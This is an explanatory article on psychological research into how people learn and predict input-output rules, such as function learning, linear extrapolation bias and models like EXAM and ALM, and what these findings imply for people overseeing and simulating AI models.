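# Which Input-Output Rules People Can Learn and Simulate, and What This Means for Overseeing AI

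## What does it mean for a person to learn or simulate a rule?

An input-output rule is any mapping from inputs to outputs, such as a formula, a set of if-then rules, or the behaviour of a trained AI model. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have studied how people learn such rules, usually by showing them examples and then testing them on new cases. The results are relevant to AI because an overseer (a person who must judge, predict or correct what an AI system does) faces much the same task. They are especially relevant to scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided.

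A bank might use an AI model to approve or reject loan applications. Each application records six yes-or-no facts, including whether the applicant has a high debt ratio and whether they have ever paid late. A reviewer has seen twenty applications with the model's decisions and must predict its decision on the twenty-first.

How hard this is depends on what information the reviewer has and what the reviewer is asked to do. With only the twenty decisions, the reviewer must infer a rule from examples. If the bank prints the rule on a card ("reject anyone with a high debt ratio and a late payment, approve everyone else"), the reviewer only has to apply it. If the card is then taken away, the reviewer must apply the rule from memory. And when a rejected applicant asks what would have led to approval, the reviewer must find a change to the input that would change the output. Rawshan, Wang and Lim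 (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, found that their 340 participants predicted a model's outputs less accurately when recalling a decision tree than when reading it, and did worse at finding such changes than at predicting outputs.

### Finding a rule from examples

Six yes-or-no facts allow 2⁶ = 64 different applications. A rule assigns "approve" or "reject" to each, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible rules. Seeing the decisions on twenty different applications eliminates all but 2⁴⁴ of them, or about 17.6 trillion. Exactly half of the remaining rules approve any given application that the reviewer has not yet seen, so the reviewer cannot predict its decision better than chance from the examples alone.

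People usually do better than chance because they do not treat all those rules as equally likely. A reviewer will expect late payments to count against an applicant, and will probably expect two or three facts to settle most cases. Psychologists call the expectations a learner has before seeing data an inductive bias. Learners use them to choose between rules that fit the data equally well. The bias helps the reviewer if the model matches it and misleads the reviewer otherwise, and the twenty examples may not show whether it matches.

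The same holds for numerical outputs. Suppose the model sets an interest rate from the applicant's income, and the reviewer has seen incomes between $30,000 and $90,000. Predicting the rate for a new income of $60,000 is interpolation, since the input lies between examples already seen. Predicting it for $200,000 is extrapolation, since the input lies outside their range. If a curve f(x) passes through all the examples x₁ to xₙ, then so does f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) for any number c, and outside the range the added term grows without limit. So the data constrain extrapolation very weakly. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, point out that extrapolation for this reason gives a learner's prior beliefs more influence, and reveals biases that errors in interpolation can hide. (The best known of them is a tendency to continue along a straight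 line.)

The reviewer may get the twenty-first application right without having found a rule, by remembering and repeating the decision made for a similar applicant. This strategy, called exemplar memory, works well as long as new cases resemble old ones.

Rules also differ in how their inputs combine. An additive rule sums a separate contribution from each input, such as two points for a steady job and minus three for a late payment. In an interaction, the effect of one input depends on the value of others, as when a guarantor matters only for applicants without a steady job. The order of an interaction is the number of inputs that a person must consider together, which is two in this example. If the model adds up points and approves everyone above a cutoff, the decision is not additive even though the score is, because a late payment changes the outcome only for applicants close to the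 cutoff. A reviewer who sees only the decisions will therefore find interactions that are not in the scoring formula.

### Simulating a model

Forward simulation is predicting a model's output for a given input. Counterfactual simulation is predicting how the output changes when the input changes, or finding a change that alters the output. Rawshan and colleagues formalize both tasks for a model f that turns an input x into a decision ŷ = f(x). In the forward task, the person sees x, with or without an explanation, and tries to guess ŷ. In the counterfactual task, the person edits one attribute of x to get x′ and succeeds if f(x′) differs from ŷ.

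Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set the counterfactual task differently. They made the edits themselves and asked people to predict the new output, because this is easier to run at scale than asking people for creative edits. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different skill from thinking of one. The loan reviewer who can tell an applicant that paying off a debt would get them approved may still be unable to suggest it unprompted. Real borrowers sometimes think of such changes themselves. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes people who raise their credit scores by requesting larger credit lines while spending no more than before, which lowers their debt ratio without making them any better able to repay.

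The explanation on the card is often a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the complex one. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. The reviewer's guess can be checked against either the surrogate or the model itself, and a single accuracy figure can hide which one the reviewer missed. If a surrogate has 90% fidelity, a reviewer applies it correctly 80% of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the reviewer matches the model in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases (the second term counts the cases in which two mistakes cancel). Improving the surrogate and applying it more carefully are separate ways to raise that number.

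### Scoring

The usual score for numerical outputs is the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the person's predictions and the true outputs. A reviewer who guesses rates of 5, 7 and 9% when the model sets 6, 7 and 12% has errors of 1, 0 and 3 points, and a mean absolute deviation of 1.33. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) also scored simulation by distance. Participants guessed what price a model would predict for an apartment, and their error was the gap between the guess and the prediction. The measure has no built-in pass mark, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another group's score, or with the score of someone who always answers with the average. Lucas and colleagues note that human deviations reflect errors in producing a response as well as errors in estimating the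 rule. Someone who knows the curve perfectly but sets a slider carelessly will therefore look like a poor learner.

For two-way choices, the score is accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. That figure is exact for the task in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), where participants studied a ranked feed of social media posts and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. In the loan case, if the model approves 80% of applicants, a reviewer who always says "approve" scores 80% but has learned almost nothing. The tester must therefore either balance the outputs or compare the reviewer's accuracy with the score from always giving the most common answer. Small tests are also unreliable. On sixteen balanced cases, a person who guesses every answer has about a 4% chance of getting twelve or more right.

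To show what an explanation contributes, even a balanced test needs a baseline score without explanations, because people bring general knowledge and learn from bare examples. Hase and Bansal measured this baseline directly. Their participants, undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics, saw sixteen inputs with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then reviewed the same sixteen examples with explanations added and predicted again. Before seeing any explanation, they were right 62.7% of the time on movie reviews and 70.7% of the time on records of people's incomes. Any change in the second round could partly reflect the second look at the examples. Hase and Bansal kept the explained inputs out of the test, since many explanations nearly state the model's output. They also balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that nobody could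 succeed by giving the true answer in place of the model's. That last control matters a good deal when the person tested is a loan reviewer with firm views on who deserves credit.

Simulatability, in this experimental sense, is how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs, and researchers usually report it with and without an explanation. The simple difference between the two accuracies has a drawback, which is that a high baseline leaves little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide by the room available:

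normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means that explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they had no effect, and a negative value means they made it worse. The value is unstable when the baseline is close to 100%.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) shows how much the baseline can change the reading of a result. In the study, 28 people predicted a language model's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions with 63.4% accuracy when they saw its explanations. Accuracy was 61.4% without the explanations, so the normalized gain from them was about 5%, even though 63.4% is a modest success compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

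The same study gives a reason to be cautious about a common shortcut, used by Mayne and colleagues for instance, in which a second AI model makes the predictions instead of a person. On questions that people had also answered, Hong and Roth's AI judge matched the human predictions only about 60% of the time. Gains measured with AI predictors are evidence about the information in an explanation, but they don't show that a person can use it.

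### Where the simulatability claim comes from

In an older and stricter sense, from Lipton's 2016 paper, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton noted that this covers two things, the size of the whole model and the work needed for one prediction. A full decision tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but only ten of them apply to any one applicant. The reviewer could use it to process an application in a minute without knowing what the tree does overall.

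Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a large enough linear model or a deep enough tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Later authors tried to specify the limit. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) stipulates a maximum of two variables for a linear regression or two levels for a tree. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) timed people and found that working through a neural network by hand sometimes took them more than half an hour.

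In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed testing interpretability with people. They objected to declaring a whole class of models interpretable and then optimising within it, which they thought relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Their proposed experiments include two simulation tests. In the forward test, a person gets an explanation and an input and must produce the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the counterfactual test, the person also gets the output and must say what to change to get a different one.

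Both papers predate large language models. Their definitions are still in use, but not always as tests on people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, repeats Lipton's definition and applies it by limiting the structure of the models.

The same system can count as simulatable under one meaning and not under the other. Nobody can step through the billions of parameters of a language model, yet most people could predict which posts it will label as political. Conversely, Popowski and colleagues found that people who saw only an algorithm's rankings could do little better than chance, even when the algorithm only counted certain terms. People could step through such a simple formula, but only if they were shown it. In alignment research, the forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* raises the objection that if a person can step through a model, the model must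 be at human level or below. That goes too far, because executing a procedure is much easier than discovering it. A reader of the post replied that training might find a radically simple rule that no human had noticed but that people could easily follow, though the reader added that deep learning does not work like that.

### Why the unit is a class of rules

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability relative to a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of assigning values to them, and limited time or computation. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three requirements. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user. The output must depend only on these shared concepts. Finally, the model may combine the concepts only in ways the user can reason about within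 those limits. A rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and" fails this last requirement, even though it is well defined, because no human can process it.

For the loan reviewer, the first premise fails if the model counts a payment as late after one day and the reviewer after thirty. The second fails if the decision also depends on something the reviewer never sees, which could be the applicant's postcode. Psychology can inform only the third, which Barbiero and colleagues express as a condition on functions. For example, a function of one concept c is linear if its value at c always equals the average of its values at c + δ and c − δ. For f(c) = c², that average is c² + δ², so the quadratic is not linear.

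The theory does not specify the class of rules that real people can handle. A weighted sum of a thousand inputs passes the linear test, although Lipton had already explained why nobody should call such a model simulatable. The theory treats sparsity, the use of few inputs, as a separate and optional condition. Barbiero and colleagues accept that mathematics determines whether a model satisfies the premises someone has chosen, but that user studies can refute the claim that a human can correctly predict the model on unseen inputs.

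Those studies have to be about classes of rules, because anyone with a good memory can reproduce twenty loan decisions without learning the rule behind them. People can learn a class, such as all additive rules on three inputs or all curves that rise and then fall, if they can see a feasible number of examples of any rule in it and then predict that rule's outputs closely on new inputs. In 1963, as Lucas and colleagues recount, the psychologist J. Douglas Carroll similarly proposed that people assume a class of functions, such as polynomials of some degree, and use the examples only to estimate the parameters.

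Testing a person on a single rule can also overstate how well they learn rules in general. In experiments that Lucas and colleagues review, each participant learned from the previous participant's answers, and over successive learners the answers tended towards a rising straight line, whatever data the first person had received. Someone who expects a rising straight line will do well on a model that happens to follow one, but their score will be very weak evidence of how they would do on a different model. An overseer cannot choose the rule, because training produces it, and often nobody knows its form in advance.

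## Which curves do people learn, and what do they predict beyond the examples?

An overseer benefits from knowing which rules are easy to learn and where people's predictions go wrong. The simplest rules have one numerical input and one numerical output, as in the loan model that sets an interest rate from income. Psychologists call learning such rules from examples "function learning", and most of their studies of it are variations on a single experiment.

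### The standard experiment

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, ran a well-known version in which 108 undergraduates had to learn how the amount of an unknown substance affects a person's level of arousal. On each trial, a screen showed three horizontal bars. The top bar filled from the left to show the amount of the substance, on a scale from 0 to 100. The student used the arrow keys to fill the second bar to the level of arousal they predicted, on a scale from 0 to 250. The third bar then filled to the correct level, and the screen displayed the size of the error. After 200 trials, the students took a one-minute break and then made 45 more predictions without feedback.

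The training inputs all lay between 30 and 70. The students were then tested on 45 new inputs, 15 inside the training range, 15 below it and 15 above it, so the test measured interpolation and extrapolation separately. The instructions had not told them to expect new inputs.

Each student learned one of three curves. The first was the straight line y = 2.2x + 30. The second rose steeply and then levelled off (DeLosh and colleagues call it exponential, although its growth slows down). The third was the quadratic y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which rises to a peak at x = 50 and then falls.

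The students also saw different numbers of distinct inputs, either 8 inputs 25 times each, 20 inputs 10 times each, or 50 inputs 4 times each. The number of inputs made no reliable difference to learning or to the later tests, although DeLosh and colleagues had thought that people might memorise the answers for a short list but look for a rule in a long one. This is mildly discouraging for overseers, because collecting more varied examples within the same range may not help them.

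### Which curves are harder

At the start of training, errors were smallest on the straight line and largest on the quadratic. By the end, the students were off by an average of 2.4 units out of 250, and their errors were similar across the curves. The curves therefore differed mostly in how quickly the students learned them.

Lucas and colleagues tabulate people's average errors (mean absolute deviations) on the training inputs for this experiment and for three from Byun's 1995 doctoral thesis, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*.

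| Experiment | Straight line | Other curves |
|---|---|---|
| DeLosh and colleagues | .10 | exponential .15, quadratic .24 |
| Byun, Experiment 1A | .15 | two power curves .20 and .23, logarithmic .30, logistic .39 |
| Byun, Experiment 1B | .20 | square root .35 |
| Byun, Experiment 2 | .18 | quadratic .28, cyclic .68 |

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the experiments differed in details and the error on the straight line alone ranges from .10 to .20. The straight line is easiest in every row. The error on the cyclic curve, which goes up and down repeatedly, was almost four times as large as on the straight line.

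In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues (1997) combined these results with about thirty years of earlier work and tentatively ranked curves by how quickly people learn them. Rising straight lines come first, followed by other rising curves, falling curves, curves that change direction, and finally cyclic curves. They also report that Byun's participants flattened the bends in the harder rising curves, guessing too low where a curve bulged upwards and too high where it sagged.

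The gap between rising and falling lines is surprising, because the two are equally simple to write down. In 1968 Naylor and Clark gave one group the rule "output = 40 + 0.8 × input" and another group "output = 90 − 0.8 × input", with some random error added to both. The group with the rising line learned faster, even though both groups saw the same spread of inputs and outputs.

People learn even a hard curve more accurately than an erratic pairing of inputs and outputs. In Carroll's 1963 study, the average error was 0.58 for people who learned a quadratic and 1.29 for a group who saw the same inputs and outputs paired erratically. Someone who memorised each pair separately would have done equally well on both.

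People can learn cyclic curves, though with difficulty. Lucas and colleagues cite experiments by Bott and Heit (2004) and Kalish (2013) as evidence. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, describe Bott and Heit's participants as surprisingly accurate even when they extrapolated. It may have helped that these participants took several rounds of extrapolation tests during the experiment, whereas most studies train people once and then test them once.

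Whether a curve is straight depends on the scale used to measure its quantities, which complicates the ranking. In 1991 Koh and Meyer trained people to respond to tones of different durations with movements of different sizes. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that straight lines were easiest to learn only when Koh and Meyer measured both quantities on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, a power curve like y = x² becomes a straight line. So it's hard to predict whether people will find a given power curve easy without knowing how they perceive its inputs and outputs.

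### Predictions outside the training range

Inside the training range, DeLosh and colleagues found an average error of 3.2 units on new inputs, barely worse than the 2.4 at the end of training. Outside that range, the students followed the general shape of their curve and gave answers far beyond any they had seen. But they consistently guessed too low on the straight line and too high on the other two curves, at both ends of the scale.

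The guesses were high because people tend to continue in a straight line from the edge of the training range, and both curves bend below that line. Psychologists call this tendency a linear bias. At the two ends of the scale, the quadratic drops almost to zero, while a straight line would give roughly 80. The students who extrapolated in both directions averaged 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end.

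The low guesses on the straight line are harder to explain, because a student who continued the line would have been right. Lucas and colleagues report a finding by Kwantes and Neal (2006) that people's extrapolations tend towards lines that slope upwards and pass through zero. That fits the low guesses at the low end, where the true line meets the axis at 30, but not those at the high end. A line from zero through the middle of the training data would be steeper than the true one, so guesses at the high end would have been too high. The response bar may have contributed, because it stopped at 250, the value of the line at x = 100, and so left little room to guess too high near the top.

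Byun also found that people relied on their prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the training curve very well. A loan reviewer with firm ideas about income and risk might predict a model's rates accurately for ordinary incomes but revert to those ideas for very high incomes.

Individuals differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Of the 36 students who learned the quadratic, 29 extrapolated at both ends, and some of them tracked the true curve closely. Five extrapolated at the low end only. The other two did not extrapolate and repeated outputs from training, as a person relying on exemplar memory would. DeLosh and colleagues note that training and interpolation scores alone would not have revealed these differences. Testing overseers only on familiar kinds of input could miss such differences too.

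DeLosh and colleagues trained 24 more students on the quadratic, this time with a story about plant hormones and only 60 trials. They told the students to learn each pair but didn't mention that any relationship existed. The students' extrapolations were nearly identical to those in the first experiment.

Faulty memory cannot fully explain why people learn different curves. In *Function estimation*, Little, Shiffrin and Laham (2024) showed all the examples at once in printed scatterplots and asked about 170 psychology students to draw the curve that had generated the points. Some students drew smooth curves through the overall trend, while others followed the local ups and downs.

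### Exponential growth

On a curve that bends upwards, linear bias produces the opposite error, making predictions too low. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor at every step, so a straight continuation falls further and further below it. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people exponentially growing pollution levels for five successive years and asked them to predict later ones. The predictions rose in roughly a straight line.

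Wagenaar and Sagaria also proposed a formula for the error, which appears again in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. The series y = e^(bx) grows by a factor of e^b at each step, but people continue it as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. For example, if a quantity doubles at every step (e^b = 2), then with α = 1 and β = 0.2, people continue it as if the factor were 2^0.2, or about 1.15. After five steps, the quantity has grown to 32 times its starting value, but people predict that it has only doubled. The paper also reports that more data points did not improve people's extrapolations.

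The form of the question makes a difference. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found gross underestimation with both numbers and graphs, but much less of it when they presented decreasing series instead of increasing ones. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extrapolate trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. Their participants continued linear trends precisely and with little bias. This suggests that the low guesses on DeLosh's straight line had something to do with that particular task. (Graphs with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which exponential growth looks straight, reduce the error on exponential trends.)

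The COVID-19 pandemic prompted several more experiments. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* asked people to estimate how many cases an epidemic would cause in 30 days. The correct answer was about 1 million. Among people given the growth rate, the median answer was 15,000, and 90% guessed too low. Among those given the doubling time instead, the median was 256,000. Other participants estimated how long the epidemic would take to reach 1 million cases, and their median answer was 30 days, which was correct. Although both questions concern the same curve, a person's score on one is a poor guide to their score on the other.

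People also judge past exponential growth to be more linear than it was. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates lay close to a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Living through the pandemic did not correct the error. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants still extrapolated epidemic curves far too low, especially on linear axes and when the epidemic was more advanced.

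### What people expect before they see any data

In all these experiments, the true curve limits what people can reveal about their own expectations. The chains of learners mentioned earlier, which Lucas and colleagues review, remove this limit. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky ran them in 2007, using a method called iterated learning.

The experiment used 288 undergraduates in 32 chains of nine. The first person in each chain saw 50 examples, once each, with a horizontal bar for the input and a vertical bar for the output, and had to guess each output before seeing it. That person then predicted the outputs for 50 inputs without feedback, half of them new. The second person learned from these 50 predictions, presented as the correct answers, and then made the predictions that trained the third, and so on to the end of the chain. The students did not know that their answers would train anyone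 else.

Only the first person's examples differed between the four conditions, each of which had eight chains:

- a rising line, y = x
- a falling line, y = 101 − x
- a U-shaped curve
- random pairs of inputs and outputs

Each person's answers combine what they saw with what they already expected. The information in the original examples therefore fades as the chain gets longer, while shared expectations influence the answers at every step. Without shared expectations, the chains should have diverged or become random.

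Within a few people, 28 of the 32 chains settled on a rising straight line, and the later answers tended towards slope one and intercept zero. These included at least seven of the eight chains that began with the U-shaped curve and most of those that began with random pairs, which had no rule to learn. Of the three chains that ended on a falling line, two had started on one and the third had started from random pairs. The remaining chain had not settled by the ninth person.

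All eight chains that started with a falling line passed it on at least once, and falling lines also appeared in three chains that started with something else. Lucas and colleagues take this as a sign that people find falling lines plausible, though less so than rising ones.

The chains reveal the inductive bias that guides people when the examples leave them uncertain. They do not show that people are unable to learn a U-shaped curve. Each person saw only 50 examples, and DeLosh's students, who had four times as many trials, learned a quadratic well. Copying could also explain part of the result, since a person who makes the second bar about as long as the first will produce something close to y = x. But copying would not explain why some chains kept a falling line to the end.

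An overseer who has seen only a few of a model's outputs is probably more like the students in these chains than like DeLosh's students. If so, two overseers may agree about how the model behaves because they share an expectation, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Splitting one curve into several

In the middle of some chains, people gave answers that fit no single curve. Some apparently read scattered points as a falling line on top of a rising one. This resembles knowledge partitioning, in which a person keeps separate, contradictory pieces of knowledge about a problem.

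Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang demonstrated this in 2002 by teaching participants to use wind speed and the slope of the ground to predict how fast a fire would spread. Some fires were labelled as ordinary forest fires and others as "back burns", which firefighters light on purpose to limit the damage from later fires. Participants learned a different relationship for each label, and then gave contradictory answers to the same problem when only the label changed.

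*Population of Linear Experts* (2004), by Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke, showed that people will split a relationship into parts even without labels. In the first of its three experiments, the examples formed two parallel line segments at different heights, with a gap between them. A single curve could have joined the segments, but for inputs in the gap, many people gave some answers that continued one line and some that continued the other.

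Averages hide the jumps in some individuals' answers. When Lucas and colleagues fitted a model that allows only one curve, it matched the overall trend in the first experiment but could not reproduce these jumps. They had individual answers from only 12 participants across the three experiments, so their analysis is weak evidence of how common splitting is. It does suggest that anyone testing an overseer should repeat some questions. If a reviewer predicts an interest rate of 6% on one occasion and 10% on another for the same income, the average of 8% may exactly match the AI's output, even though the reviewer never predicted 8%.

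Splitting the examples between two rules is often reasonable. Some hybrid cars respond differently to the same pressure on the accelerator depending on whether the combustion engine is running, and a driver who cannot tell whether it is running will see two relationships. A loan model might also treat two kinds of applicant differently. In the experiments, people sometimes saw two rules when one would have been enough, which is a problem only if the model really has one.

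### Does a bad prediction mean that a person missed the rule?

Most of this evidence consists of people's predictions, from which researchers infer what they have learned. Said and Fischer object that a person can find the right rule and then fail to apply it. Turning a curve into a number takes working memory, and errors in one prediction can carry over into the next. Some people may choose a straight line because it is easier, even though they know the rule is curved. If Said and Fischer are right, a good extrapolation is evidence that a person has found the rule, but a bad one is only weak evidence that the person has not.

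To test this, Said and Fischer asked 511 people online to follow three bacteria cultures whose numbers fell slowly at first and then faster and faster. For each culture, participants guessed the count at eight time points, with feedback after each guess, and then predicted the next five without feedback. Straight-line predictions do badly on these curves. For the first culture, extending the line through the last two training points gives a final count of about 649, while the true count is 194.

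Just before or just after making these predictions, the participants also picked which of six graphs best matched the culture. Two graphs were straight, two had the correct kind of curve and two were bell-shaped. Fewer than 20% of the extrapolations were accurate enough to count as following the rule, but people picked the correct shape more than half the time, and both the correct shape and steepness more than a quarter of the time. Even when their predictions had followed a straight decline, they picked the correct curve 61% of the time and a straight line only 24% of the time. When their predictions had been flat, they still picked the correct shape 46% of the time.

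These figures overstate how many people knew the shape, because a random guess is right one time in three. If everyone who didn't know guessed at random, about 40% of the people with straight predictions knew the shape, and about 20% of those with flat ones. The graph test also misses some people who did know the shape. Of those who extrapolated accurately, 35% picked a wrong shape.

Said and Fischer's second experiment, with 660 people and two of the cultures, dealt with the guessing problem by having one group draw the curve on a grid. Two other groups typed numbers, one of them with all earlier values still on screen. Keeping the values in view made no difference, which counts against the idea that people fail simply because they forget earlier points. Across both typing groups, 19% counted as rule learners for the first culture and 17% for the second, compared with 50% and 57% in the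 drawing group.

Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because typed answers had to be close to the true values, while drawings only had to bend in the right way. Said and Fischer tried several criteria for the drawings. The strictest required the slope from the first drawn point to each later one to become steadily steeper, and under it the shares fell to 20% and 29%. Those shares are still higher than for typed answers, but only slightly for the first culture.

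The objection does hold for the general shape of a curve. A fair number of people who extrapolate in a straight line know that the curve bends, and an overseer who knows this might be able to tell that a model's output will be higher than a straight-line projection. But forward simulation requires predicting the output itself. If a reviewer knows that a model's interest rates rise faster and faster as loans get larger, but predicts 7% where the model sets 12%, they have the right idea of the rule but still can't predict what the model will do.

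## Why do people expect straight lines, and can theory predict what they will learn?

Psychologists have tested people on perhaps a dozen kinds of curve, and an AI model will rarely follow any of them exactly. Predicting how people will do on other curves requires a theory of how they learn curves in general. Several such theories exist, and their predictions differ most outside the range of inputs people trained on.

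Suppose a person learns y = x² from the inputs 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and remembers all five outputs (9, 16, 25, 36 and 49). The true output at x = 9 is 81. Someone who repeats the output of the most similar remembered input will answer 49. Someone who fits one straight line to all five points will answer 67. Someone who continues the line through the last two points, which rises by 13 per step, will answer 49 + 2 × 13 = 75.

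Lucas and colleagues report that, for quadratics, people's average answers fall between the true curve and a straight line through the nearest training points. DeLosh's students fit this description at the low end of the scale, but not clearly at the high end. Here the range is only 75 to 81 at x = 9, but the gap between line and curve grows quickly. It is d² + d at a distance d beyond the last training input, so at x = 20 the line gives 218 and the curve gives 400.

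### Rules or remembered examples

The oldest theories hold that people learn an explicit rule. Busemeyer and colleagues write the general form as

y = b₀f₀(x) + b₁f₁(x) + … + bₖfₖ(x)

where the functions f are fixed building blocks and learning means finding the numbers b. Carroll's 1963 proposal used the powers of x as building blocks, which makes the rule a polynomial. In 1974 Brehmer added an order of search, in which people try a straight line first, then a quadratic, then a cubic. Koh and Meyer's version from 1991 uses logarithms instead:

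ln y = b₀ + b₁ ln x + b₂(ln x)² + …

Koh and Meyer assumed that people gradually adjust all the numbers to reduce both the size of their errors and the curvature of the rule, with curvature mattering most early in training. Which curves should be easy to learn depends on the choice of building blocks. For example, y = x² counts as a straight line in Koh and Meyer's theory, but in Brehmer's it is a guess people make after trying a straight line.

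In these theories, people prefer straight lines because they start their search for a rule there. But the theories also predict that a person who has found the right rule will be as accurate outside the training range as inside it, and will answer 81 in the example. DeLosh and colleagues tested this by fitting both kinds of rule to the last 50 training trials of their experiment, then predicting the students' later answers without further adjustment. The polynomial model extrapolated the straight line and the quadratic perfectly, so it did not reproduce the errors that people made on both. The logarithmic model made errors, but they differed from people's. It also needed a fifth-degree polynomial to fit a straight line.

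The associative learning model, or ALM, has no rule at all. It is a small network in which each input node represents one possible input, xᵢ, and each output node represents one possible output, yⱼ. It works in four steps:

1. An input x activates each input node according to how close it is: aᵢ(x) = exp(−γ(x − xᵢ)²).
2. The activation passes through learned weights to the output nodes: Oⱼ(x) = Σᵢ wⱼᵢaᵢ(x).
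3. The response is the average of the possible outputs, weighted by their activation: m(x) = Σⱼ yⱼOⱼ(x) / Σⱼ Oⱼ(x).
4. The correct output z then activates the output nodes near it, fⱼ(z) = exp(−γ(z − yⱼ)²), and each weight changes by α[fⱼ(z) − Oⱼ(x)]aᵢ(x).

γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and α sets the speed of learning. ALM is a form of exemplar memory in which learning about one input carries over to similar inputs. It interpolates well, but in the example it would answer about 49. DeLosh and colleagues tried setting γ so low that similarity stretched across the whole response scale, and ALM's extrapolations still fell far short of the students'.

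They therefore proposed the extrapolation-association model, or EXAM, which learns exactly as ALM does but answers differently. It finds the training input xᵢ closest to the new input x, retrieves the responses to its two neighbours, and extends a line from it:

y = m(xᵢ) + S(x − xᵢ), where S = [m(xᵢ₊₁) − m(xᵢ₋₁)] / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

At the edge of the training range there is no neighbour on the far side, so EXAM calculates the slope S from the last two points and gives 75. On this theory, people remember examples, not a straight line, and they produce the line only when they have to answer a question their memory does not cover.

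EXAM can also produce the low guesses on DeLosh's straight line. The model's responses start at zero and rise towards the correct values during training. Inputs at the ends of the training range have neighbours on only one side, so they benefit less from feedback on similar inputs. If learning is slow and similarity is broad, the responses to them are still too low when training stops, and the line extended from them is too low as well. But this depends on the model's settings. When DeLosh and colleagues used the same settings for all three curves, EXAM extrapolated the straight line accurately.

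McDaniel and Busemeyer (2005), in *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation*, gave the rule theories proper learning mechanisms, compared the models again, and found that EXAM still performed better. Gorman compared EXAM with ALM on data from 156 people who had practised hitting target speeds. Only EXAM reproduced their ability to tell all six targets apart, including the unpractised ones. But when Gorman fitted the models to the training data alone, EXAM was no more accurate than ALM for people who had practised several targets.

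EXAM cannot account for people who extrapolate a curve as a curve. It also gives one typical answer per input, so it cannot reproduce the way some people jump between two answers. The population of linear experts, or POLE, can reproduce these jumps. It contains many lines, y = aₖ + bₖx, and learned weights determine which line it uses for each input. It can build a curve from short straight pieces, or switch between two lines at the same input. Lucas and colleagues note that POLE reproduces the overlapping rising and falling lines in the chains of learners, but that its extrapolations differ from people's.

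ALM, EXAM and POLE all learn gradually. Brehmer's theory instead implies a sudden change when a person finds the right kind of rule, and some evidence supports this. Byun found abrupt changes in people's hypotheses from one trial to the next, and Seow reports preliminary signs of similar jumps in some learners. Some people may test rules while others rely on remembered examples, in which case no single mechanism will fit everyone.

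### Rules and similarity as one calculation

Lucas and colleagues ask what an ideal learner with certain expectations would predict, leaving aside the mechanism. Such a learner follows Bayes' rule, so the probability it assigns to a function after seeing the examples is proportional to the function's prior probability times the probability of the examples if that function is true. Writing down a prior over all possible functions is difficult, so they use a Gaussian process, which describes expectations about a function through a kernel.

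A kernel K(x, x′) is a formula for how strongly a person expects the outputs at two inputs, x and x′, to vary together. For a loan reviewer who expects similar incomes to get similar interest rates, K is high for $60,000 and $61,000 and low for $60,000 and $200,000. The usual formula for this expectation is the radial basis kernel, K(x, x′) = θ₁² exp(−(x − x′)²/θ₂²), where θ₂ sets how quickly K falls as the inputs move apart.

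The learner's best prediction for a new input, called the predictive mean, is

ŷ = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹t

Here, t is the list of outputs already seen, k is the list of kernel values between the new input and each old one, and K is the table of kernel values among the old inputs. The term σ²I allows for random error in the outputs. The result is a weighted sum of remembered outputs, with weights that depend on the kernel.

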